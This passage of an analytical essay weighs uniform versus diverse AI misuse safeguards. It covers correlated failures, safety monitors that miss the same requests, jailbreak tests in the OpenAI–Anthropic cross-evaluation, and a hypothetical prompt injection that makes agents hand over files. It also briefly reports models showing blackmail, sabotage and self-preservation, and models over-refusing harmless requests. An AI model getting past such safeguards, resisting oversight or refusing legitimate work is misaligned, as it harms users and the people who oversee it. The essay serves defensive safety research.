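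A common minimum could also make strict developers less strict. If customers and regulators check only whether a company meets the standard, a company that exceeds it gets no credit for what it spends on extra protection. In the example, suppose a rule requires each developer to stop at least 80 of the 100 misusers. E improves from 40 to 80, but A, B and C drop to 80.

If everyone switches, letting the strict developers relax adds no harm, because 20 people succeed either way. If nobody switches, 20 people also succeed, which is one more than before the rule existed. Relaxing is therefore most dangerous when people don't switch, which is when the weakest-link argument is least true.

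It is uncertain whether developers would relax. The Future of Life Institute found that their safety frameworks became more detailed as legal deadlines approached, which is mildly reassuring, though a longer document doesn't prove a model is safer. A rule could reduce the temptation by becoming stricter over time, or by requiring companies to publish test results so customers can see who exceeds it.

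### Which threats fit the argument

The table applies the argument to five threats. Its last column assumes that only the leading closed developers agree on a minimum.

| Threat | Can several developers' models do it? | Do misusers switch? | Does refusing cost customers? | Would the minimum help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Determined ones would | Some, through false alarms | Yes, until open-weight models are good enough |
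| Finding new flaws in software | A few can | Determined ones would | Yes, security testers | For some months |
| Attacks using known flaws | Yes, including open-weight ones | Yes | Yes, security testers | Very little |
| Fraudulent letters | Nearly all can | They easily could | Yes, because honest letters look the same | Very little |
| Sexualised images of real people | Yes | Many casual users don't | Apparently | Yes, mainly against casual users |

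Advice on weapons comes closest to fitting all five steps of the argument. The few people who want it are likely to be persistent, and a single success could kill many people. The claim about customers has the weakest evidence. Filters annoy some biologists and chemists but few others, and a developer with poor safeguards against giving this advice may not have put in the work. A common minimum would help in either case.

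Uniform safeguards would help only while open-weight models can't give equally good advice. Epoch AI estimates that these models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, but the gap in biology or chemistry could be longer or shorter. The argument also applies to finding new software flaws while only a few closed models can do it, but not once cheaper models catch up, as they have on many hacking tasks.

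The argument for uniform safeguards is weakest for fraud. A scammer can use an open-weight model on his own computer to write a letter that appears to come from a bank, so stricter chatbots would mostly inconvenience people writing legitimate letters. The case for a shared minimum standard on sexualised images is strong, but for a different reason, because many of the people it would stop wouldn't look for another tool.

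## Why identical safeguards can fail together

A correlated failure occurs when several safeguards fail to the same attack because they share a design, supplier or training data. If all developers use identical safeguards, misusers can't switch to a laxer model, but any mistake in those safeguards affects every developer.

### Five developers and an unknown hole

Suppose five developers use identical safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that the shared design contains a hole nobody has noticed. Either all five safeguards have the hole or none does, so there is a 10% chance that all five models are open to attack.

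If the safeguards are independent, a hole in one doesn't make a hole in another more likely. The chance that none of the five has a hole is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one does. The chance that all five have holes is one in 100,000.

| Models open to attack | Identical safeguards | Independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One | 0% | 33% |
| Two | 0% | 7% |
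| Three or four | 0% | 0.9% |
| All five | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average number open | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Making safeguards different makes holes less likely to appear in every model at once, but it doesn't remove any, so the average is the same. The weakest-link problem also applies here, because someone who wants a recipe for a poison needs only one vulnerable model, and the chance of finding one rises from 10% to 41%.

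Other attacks do disproportionately more damage when they work on more models. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page can make AI agents hand over their users' files. If it works on only one developer's agents, customers can switch to another's while the first repairs the fault. If it works on all five developers' agents, customers have no safe alternative among them. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of being affected, and damage grows with the square of the number affected, so an attack that affects two developers does four times the damage of one that affects a single developer. If one affected developer means one unit of damage, the expected damage is 2.5 units with identical safeguards and 0.7 with independent ones. If damage grew only in proportion to the number affected, it would be 0.5 units either way.

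Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. If half of each developer's risk came from a shared filter and half from its own work, the chance of at least one open model would be about 28%, and the chance of five would be 5%, almost all of it from the shared filter.

Identical safeguards are easier to repair, because one fix works for everyone. In the example, identical safeguards have 0.1 separate holes on average and independent ones have 0.5, so developers with independent safeguards have five times as many to find. Five companies that pool their staff may also build a better filter than any of them could alone. Against an attacker who needs to break only one model, a shared filter is better than five independent ones as long as its chance of a hole is below 41%. But attackers have more reason to study a filter that guards five models, so its chance of a hole may soon rise above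 10%.

### Two checks in a row

An attacker may have to get past several safeguards at the same company, such as the model's training to refuse and then a separate filter. If an attack has a 10% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. If the checks are identical, any attack that passes the first also passes the second, so the chance stays at 10%.

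Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. If an attack passes the first check with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, it passes both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With both probabilities at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent checks. The formula is exact only if both checks see the same input, and in practice the first check sometimes changes what the second one sees.

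The more safeguards a developer layers, the more it matters whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The paper then compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. It concludes that the techniques that fit easily into how companies already train models share almost all of their weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, and the paper calls it exploratory. It deals more with AI systems that misbehave on their own than with people who misuse them.

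So using different safeguards helps most between the layers of one company's defences, where an attacker has to beat every layer. Between companies, it helps mainly when the harm grows with the number of systems breached. A company can also vary its own layers whether or not other companies use the same ones. If all five developers used the same pair of dissimilar checks, an attack would have a 1% chance of getting through, and if it did, it would get through at all five. If each developer instead had its own pair, independent of the others, the chance of an attack getting through at one or more of them would be about 5%.

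### Monocultures in software and banking

The usual comparison is with farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s planted a single variety of potato, and one disease destroyed the crop. According to Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in computing, in 1997.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this idea well known by arguing that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a danger to society. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda, which are self-copying programs, spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random faults, such as a disk wearing out, but they offer little protection against an attack that can reach all of them. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of computers. The paper proposed that no operating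 system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. But CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft later decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. This suggests a middle course in which everyone uses the same product, but the copies differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

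Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later found three faults in its argument (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety requires money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is much safer than two systems run by people who know less. Third, two or three operating systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and a network that contains several is vulnerable to an attack on any of them.

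The third fault is the 41% in the example above. The second probably matters most for small AI developers. A start-up with nobody who can build a good filter is likely to do better with a shared one, even if that filter sometimes fails at every company that uses it.

A clear recent case of a shared safeguard failing widely involved no attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that runs deep inside the operating system and watches for intruders. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of detection rule expected 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a rule that did require the 21st item. The program tried to read past the end of the list, which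 crashed the Windows computers running it.

The faulty CrowdStrike update was available for 78 minutes. In that time more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes how television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they didn't use the faulty file.

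The outage also shows that one repair can fix a shared flaw on many machines at once. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* says the company fixed the error by correcting one file, which protected every machine that had not yet crashed. Restoring the others took longer, and CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows installations back online ten days later.

CrowdStrike now sends such rules to a small group of computers first and checks for problems before sending them to more. A company that supplied a filter to several AI developers could do the same, updating one developer's copy before the others. This would protect against the supplier's own mistakes, but not against a flaw that only attackers know about, because every copy would already have it.

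Rules can create a monoculture too. The Basel Accords are international agreements on bank regulation, meant to reduce risk to the whole financial system. Romano (2014), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argues that they can increase that risk instead. The common rules encouraged banks around the world to follow broadly similar strategies, so errors in the rules contributed to a global crisis. For example, if a rule treats a type of loan as safer than it is, every bank has a reason to hold more of it. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, likewise warned that the largest banks had become very similar and that the newest version of the accords at the time did not take this into account.

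AI developers that use the same safeguard can all fail because of the same flaw, as can banks that follow the same rules. This is a reason for regulators to require a result from developers rather than a particular filter. Banks also lend to one another, so one failure can cause the next, whereas AI developers' safeguards aren't connected in that way. Romano proposes keeping the Basel accords but giving regulators a way to depart from them and experiment.

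### Can uniformity do harm when nothing goes wrong?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a tool can make decisions worse even without the kind of hidden flaw discussed so far. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

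Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, they can end up with worse employees on average than if neither had, because the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. Its own evaluator would give it a separate ranking. When that ranking disagrees with the shared list about who is best, the evaluator's first choice is better on average than the evaluator's second choice, so the separate ranking adds information that the second name on the shared list doesn't.

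This happens only when the algorithm is slightly better than the evaluators. If it is much better, its accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. The result applies only loosely to safeguards, because developers aren't competing for a limited supply of harmless users. But it suggests that everyone should adopt the same filter only if it is clearly better than the ones it replaces.

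### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards are language models or classifiers built from them, so it matters whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

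| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

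Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a question with one very tempting wrong answer will mislead many models that have little else in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, a simple version of the measure would score them 0.5. The paper's full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence.

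The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained only a little of this. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and neither study tested safeguards, but the trend gives reason to doubt that the next generation will be more varied.

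Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, but a clear effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

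If a developer adds a layer of defence by using a similar model to check its main model's answers, the checker is likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software security, where one kind of model may now write a program, look for attacks on it and design the tests. All three stages could miss a flaw that the model tends to overlook.

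### Different origins don't guarantee independence

Engineers saw shared failures in programs written by people before they saw them in AI. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

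*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which different models misread in the same way.

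Combining the programs still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rate, the groups would have failed on less than one case. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

Different safety monitors can also miss the same harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, including filters from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, on 647 harmful requests to a Google model. Each monitor did better on requests the model would have refused anyway than on those it would have answered. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

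Of 344 harmful requests that the model was willing to answer in some form, the best single monitor missed 153, while all seven together missed 184. The combination did worse because Karne held the total number of false alarms constant, so each monitor had to be less sensitive. Retraining one filter worked far better than combining monitors, raising the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%. One good filter may therefore protect better than several mediocre ones from different companies, which supports sharing the good one.

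Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards can fail together because some tasks are easier than others, not only because the safeguards share a design. They attacked a model protected by one of seven safeguards at a time and recorded which of 100 harmful tasks succeeded. They also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard. Two of these unprotected runs had a correlation of 0.62 because of differences in task difficulty. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Among the pairs that left out the strongest filter, adjusting for task difficulty removed 71% of the correlation.

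The strongest filter cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A company that counted these as seven layers of protection would in effect have had one. Against a second kind of attack, that filter let 19% of attempts through. The models were small and old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same task but to different attacks. An attacker may then have to find a new way past each one, a benefit of using different safeguards that the five-developer example leaves out. Even so, some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

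### Is the variety real?

A supporter of uniform safeguards could accept all of this and still argue that developers would lose little by adopting a common filter, because their current safeguards are more alike than they look. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use the same published methods and sometimes buy from the same suppliers. If their filters already share most of their weaknesses, a common filter would hardly make a joint failure more likely.

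There is a good deal of evidence that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both for variety would have seen almost no disagreement between them on those questions.

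Some visible differences also have little to do with catching misuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. The rates at which they complied with harmful requests varied much less and were almost unrelated to how often they refused harmless ones. Two models could therefore seem to an ordinary user to have completely different safeguards, even if they complied with harmful requests about equally often.

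FAR.AI found gaps between leading models, so their safeguards weren't all the same, but the safeguards may have differed only in strength. If every attack that beats the stronger safeguard also beats the weaker one, the weaker one gives no extra protection against a complete failure.

Real variety seems possible if people look for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers together, since text with shared patterns takes up less space when compressed as one file. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answers less often. Groups of five models chosen for writing differently, voting by majority, gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and the benchmarks didn't include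 attacks, but people wouldn't have found it just by counting how many companies the models came from.

The reply therefore weakens the case for keeping five similar filters at five companies, but if anything it makes a different kind of layer more valuable, since the existing ones overlap so much. The best candidates are probably checks that don't depend on a model reading a request. A developer that verifies a customer's identity, or a DNA supplier that screens an order, can still stop someone whose wording got past every filter, though each of these checks can fail in its own way.

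Developers could measure how much their safeguards overlap. The results behind Gray Swan's tracker should already show which models are vulnerable to the same attacks, and Gray Swan could publish those figures without revealing the attacks.

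## What developers learn from trying different approaches

The experimentation argument for letting developers differ is that they can find out which safeguards work by using different ones. If they all use the same filter, nobody sees how a different one would have done against the same attackers.

Suppose five developers all use a safeguard that blocks 80% of attacks. A new safeguard will turn out to block either 90% or 70%, with equal odds. The table shows how well the five are protected in the long run under three policies.

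| Policy | If the new one is better | If it is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must use the known safeguard | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone must use the new one | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| One developer tries the new one, then all adopt the better | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The new safeguard blocks 80% on average, the same as the old one, but a trial is worthwhile because developers can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't. A committee choosing one safeguard for everyone would see no advantage in the new one.

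Suppose the current safeguard is 80% effective, and each new one has an independent 50% chance of being 90% effective. If two developers each try a different new safeguard, there is a 75% chance that at least one is better than the current one, and the average effectiveness of the best safeguard found rises to 87.5%. Trying a third would raise it to 88.75%. Five developers who all test the same idea learn little more than one would.

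The five developers could also agree to switch to the new safeguard for a month. But if it failed, all five would be less protected. They would also have to compare its results with the old safeguard's results from a different month, and the attackers might have changed in between. If only one developer switches, they can compare both safeguards over the same month.

Developers can learn from each other's approaches only if they measure results in the same way. A filter that stops 90% of last year's jailbreaks may be worse than one that stops 75% of this year's. Developers also have to share their results, including the failures, and be willing to replace a safeguard they built themselves. The harm from a failed trial also has to be tolerable.

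If everyone adopts the winner, the developers go back to having identical safeguards that can fail together, so somebody has to keep trying alternatives.

### Can developers share too much?

A group that shares every result at once can give up on a good idea too early. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between a familiar method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

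The scientists learn about the new method only while someone is using it. If a few early trials go badly by chance and everyone hears about them, everyone may return to the familiar method, and nobody will produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only some scientists hear about the bad results, the others keep using the new method. In the simulations, groups that communicated less could be more reliable, but took longer to reach an answer.

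Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, found a similar result with a different cause. Each of their simulated problem-solvers copied the best solution it could see if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution before anyone found a better one.

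Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with different numbers and found that communicating less helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the new method is barely better or each scientist has little data. They conclude that cutting communication is generally poor advice. In one set of simulations with ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the benefit was visible only when the new method's advantage was below about 2.5 percentage points. The new safeguard in the example is ten points better or worse, so developers would probably do best to share their results.

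Unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, developers can agree that one of them will continue a trial despite poor early results. They can then keep gathering evidence without hiding results from each other.

Lazer and Friedman's warning about copying seems harder to dismiss, and an experiment with people gives it some support. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer had groups of 16 work on a complex problem and varied who was connected to whom. People in tightly clustered groups gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. One laboratory experiment can't settle how large companies should behave, but it suggests that developers could share facts about attacks widely and still design their defences separately.

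### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their results at the same time in late August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that run outside the models, so the results mostly reflect what the models learned in training.

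One test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as translating it or asking about the past. The score was based on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, scored slightly higher than the Claude models. But after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

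Even when two companies' models are given the same test, the grading may favour one company's style. In one case, a landlord who disliked children, old people and disabled people wanted something more professional to tell prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 declined to help him discriminate, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and reminded him of fair housing law, which the grader counted as a failure.

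Some differences between the models were real. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased as questions about history. When asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, both Claude models listed tactics, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

In a milder and perhaps more instructive test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving them the answer, then tried to talk it into breaking the rule. The two best models, o3 and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, failed in different ways. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a request on behalf of a blind learner, but was more easily fooled by someone who claimed to be a fellow tutor or to have new instructions. o3 showed the opposite pattern. Each company could therefore study a rival's model that was strong where its own was weak, as the experimentation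 argument predicts.

Anthropic's tests covered simulated misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Both companies designed their tests to be difficult, so the results don't show how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use.

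OpenAI also warned against treating its results as a fair comparison between models. In one test, it took conversations in which people had searched for weaknesses in particular models and replayed them to other models. A model could do well on this test simply because nobody had designed an attack for it.

Comparisons can also fail to show which approach is better. On factual questions, with web browsing disabled, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the time. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but also made up more information. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

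It is hard to find anything that either company changed because of the exercise. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched work it was already doing, and it had released GPT-5, which was more resistant to misuse, about three weeks before the reports came out. OpenAI also said it had re-examined some of its own tests, so the exercise may have improved OpenAI's measurement of its safeguards more than the safeguards themselves.

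OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the agreement would have been legally binding, would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have barred both from keeping the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast for the claim that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage.

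Ehsan suggests that such deals expose trade secrets, let the tester copy the model by distillation, and create a written record of risk that could be used in a lawsuit. The first two explanations seem weak, because any paying customer can question a commercial model, and testers would learn more than customers only if the companies again relaxed their safeguards. The legal worry is more plausible, because a company that releases a model after a rival has documented a danger would find it hard to argue in court that it didn't know.

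### Safe completions and separate classifiers

OpenAI and Anthropic have also focused on different ways of handling dangerous requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method the company used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either answer or refuse. Safe-completion training instead rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can.

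OpenAI scores each answer a model gives during training for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose someone asks how a nerve agent works. Full instructions for making one might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a total of 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.1. An explanation of how it affects the body and how doctors treat it might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer.

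The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) check both requests and answers, and can block an exchange regardless of what the main model would have done. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

| | Safe completions | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Trains the model to leave out dangerous details | Blocks the request or the answer |
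| Measured effect on misuse | Safer answers, especially to dual-use questions, and less severe failures | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Measured effect on harmless requests | More helpful answers than from models trained to refuse | Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Added running cost | Little, because the change is in training | About 24% more computing in the first version |

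The figures for classifiers come from 10,000 jailbreak attempts that Anthropic generated automatically. People did better when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By January 2026, Anthropic had a version that was cheaper to run and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

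OpenAI found its improvements both when it compared GPT-5 with o3 and in a controlled comparison of training methods. But it scored answers for safety and helpfulness, while Anthropic counted successful attacks and refusals, so these results don't show which company's method is better. A grader like the one that failed Opus 4 for its answer to the landlord would also underrate models trained with safe completions, because they learn to redirect people instead of refusing.

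The methods have different weaknesses. A chemistry teacher may get a useful partial answer from a model trained on safe completions where a classifier would block the whole conversation. But unless a separate system monitors the conversation, an attacker who fools that model faces no other check. Someone could also collect many safe partial answers and try to combine them into something dangerous.

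A developer can use both methods, as OpenAI did when it ran separate monitors for dangerous biology alongside GPT-5. OpenAI had used classifiers to moderate content for years, so it did not necessarily borrow the idea from Anthropic. There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic has adopted safe completions. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests don't show which method works better, because later models from both companies withstood the attacks and each had several safeguards.

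A better comparison would test one model with neither method, with each alone, and with both, using the same attacks and the same harmless questions every time. If safe completions made the model more helpful and the classifiers stopped most of the remaining attacks, both companies would have reason to combine the two methods.

### Who pays for a failed trial?

The developer chooses the experiment, but the public may suffer if it fails. In the opening example, suppose 100 people a month try to misuse the five developers' models, and all of them can freely switch to the model that is easiest to misuse. As long as every developer blocks 80% of them, 20 people succeed each month.

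Suppose five developers each have safeguards that block 80% of misuse attempts, and attackers make 100 attempts a month, always where the safeguards are weakest. One developer tries a new safeguard for a month, and it is equally likely to block 70% or 90%. If it blocks 70%, all the attackers go to that developer and 30 attempts succeed. If it blocks 90%, 20 still succeed, because attackers can use the other four developers. The trial therefore allows five extra successes on average. Afterwards, all five developers adopt the new safeguard if it worked better and keep the old one if it didn't, which prevents an average of five successes a month. The trial prevents more successes than it allows if developers can use what they learned for longer than the trial lasted.

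This calculation may be acceptable for spam, but much less so for biological weapons, where one successful attempt at misuse during the trial could cause harm that no later improvement would undo.

Developers can avoid many of these problems by experimenting before they rely on the result. They can run a new filter alongside the old one and record what it would have blocked, without letting it block anything. This doesn't show how attackers would react to being blocked. Developers can also pay people to attack the filter. Anthropic gave its first classifiers to 183 outside testers, who spent more than 3,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic learned this without deploying it to customers.

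Safeguards are harder to compare when the catastrophes they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose one safeguard would let a catastrophe through every ten years on average, and another every twenty. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 90% with the first and 95% with the second, so one such year is almost no evidence about which is better.

Developers have to rely on tests instead, and small differences between strong safeguards take many tests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a safeguard that blocks 80% of attacks and one that blocks 90%, a developer needs to test each against about 200 independent attacks. Distinguishing 99.8% from 99.9% takes more than 23,000 attacks on each. OpenAI's roughly 1,200 attacks were disguised versions of only 60 questions, so they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent attacks would. Zollman's warning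 is more relevant when the differences are this small, because a few unlucky results could lead everyone to drop a slightly better safeguard.

Developers may also publish only their successes. Suppose 20 developers each test a worthless filter, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look useful. There is a 64% chance that at least one developer gets a good result. If the others don't publish their results, the whole industry may adopt the worthless filter.

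Testing by a rival helps reveal failures, because the rival has no reason to hide them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results unflattering to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported tests in which Claude did better. However, a rival may have reason to exaggerate failures. Developers could also register their trials with an outside body before starting, as medical researchers do, so that others would notice if a result never appeared.

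### Using the same tests on different safeguards

Developers can learn more from the differences between their safeguards if they coordinate on tests. When they all use the same test, each developer can compare its results with the others' and learn something about its own choices, which it can't do if each developer tests privately in its own way.

OpenAI similarly concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standardised testing tools would make future rounds easier, and that independent evaluators such as the American and British government institutes could be particularly useful. Developers can use some tools without an agreement between companies. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one, Petri, an openly available program that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that an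 earlier round of tests found harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, in models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own.

Outside evaluators can spare companies from having to trust a competitor. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

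Developers may move towards whatever a common test rewards, as with Artificial Analysis' index. If the grader gives refusals higher scores, developers have a reason to abandon safe completions even where those work better. Testers can reduce this risk by grading whether an answer would actually help someone do harm. They should also keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, or developers will learn to pass the test without becoming any safer.

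Even a good test of finished products shows only which company did best, not why, because the products differ in many ways at once. To find out why, each developer would have to repeat the test with one safeguard switched off and share the result. Publishing that result could show attackers which safeguard to target, but developers could exchange results privately, as Frontier Model Forum members already do with jailbreaks.

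## Who sets a common rule and who answers for it

If developers adopt a common test or rule, someone has to write it, and someone has to answer for it if it is wrong. Social media platforms faced this problem before AI developers did. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Douek (2020) used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or users without adequate oversight.

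### The content cartel argument

When one platform wrongly removes a video, the person who posted it knows which company to complain to and can post it elsewhere. Douek argues that a joint system weakens both protections.

Companies that share a list also share its mistakes, even when the list covers child abuse imagery, the category people agree on most. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers that used the list then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could no longer edit Wikipedia.

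If every platform makes the same mistake, the user has nowhere else to go. This can happen without an agreement between platforms. After Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones from iTunes, other large platforms quickly did the same. Mark Zuckerberg decided to ban him from Facebook at 3 a.m., after hearing about Apple's move. The ban may have been right, but it's unlikely that the companies all finished weighing the case independently at the same time.

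Joint systems also make it hard to find out who made a decision. Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate, made this criticism of the terrorism database run by GIFCT, the platforms' counter-terrorism forum. As Douek reports it, only members know what the database contains or who added each item, and outsiders have no established way to audit or challenge an entry. Companies can also use one another's decisions to avoid scrutiny of their own. In 2019 Google removed accounts it linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong, and said only that the accounts were consistent with what Facebook and Twitter had found. Twitter published its data, and so received most of the criticism for removing innocent accounts.

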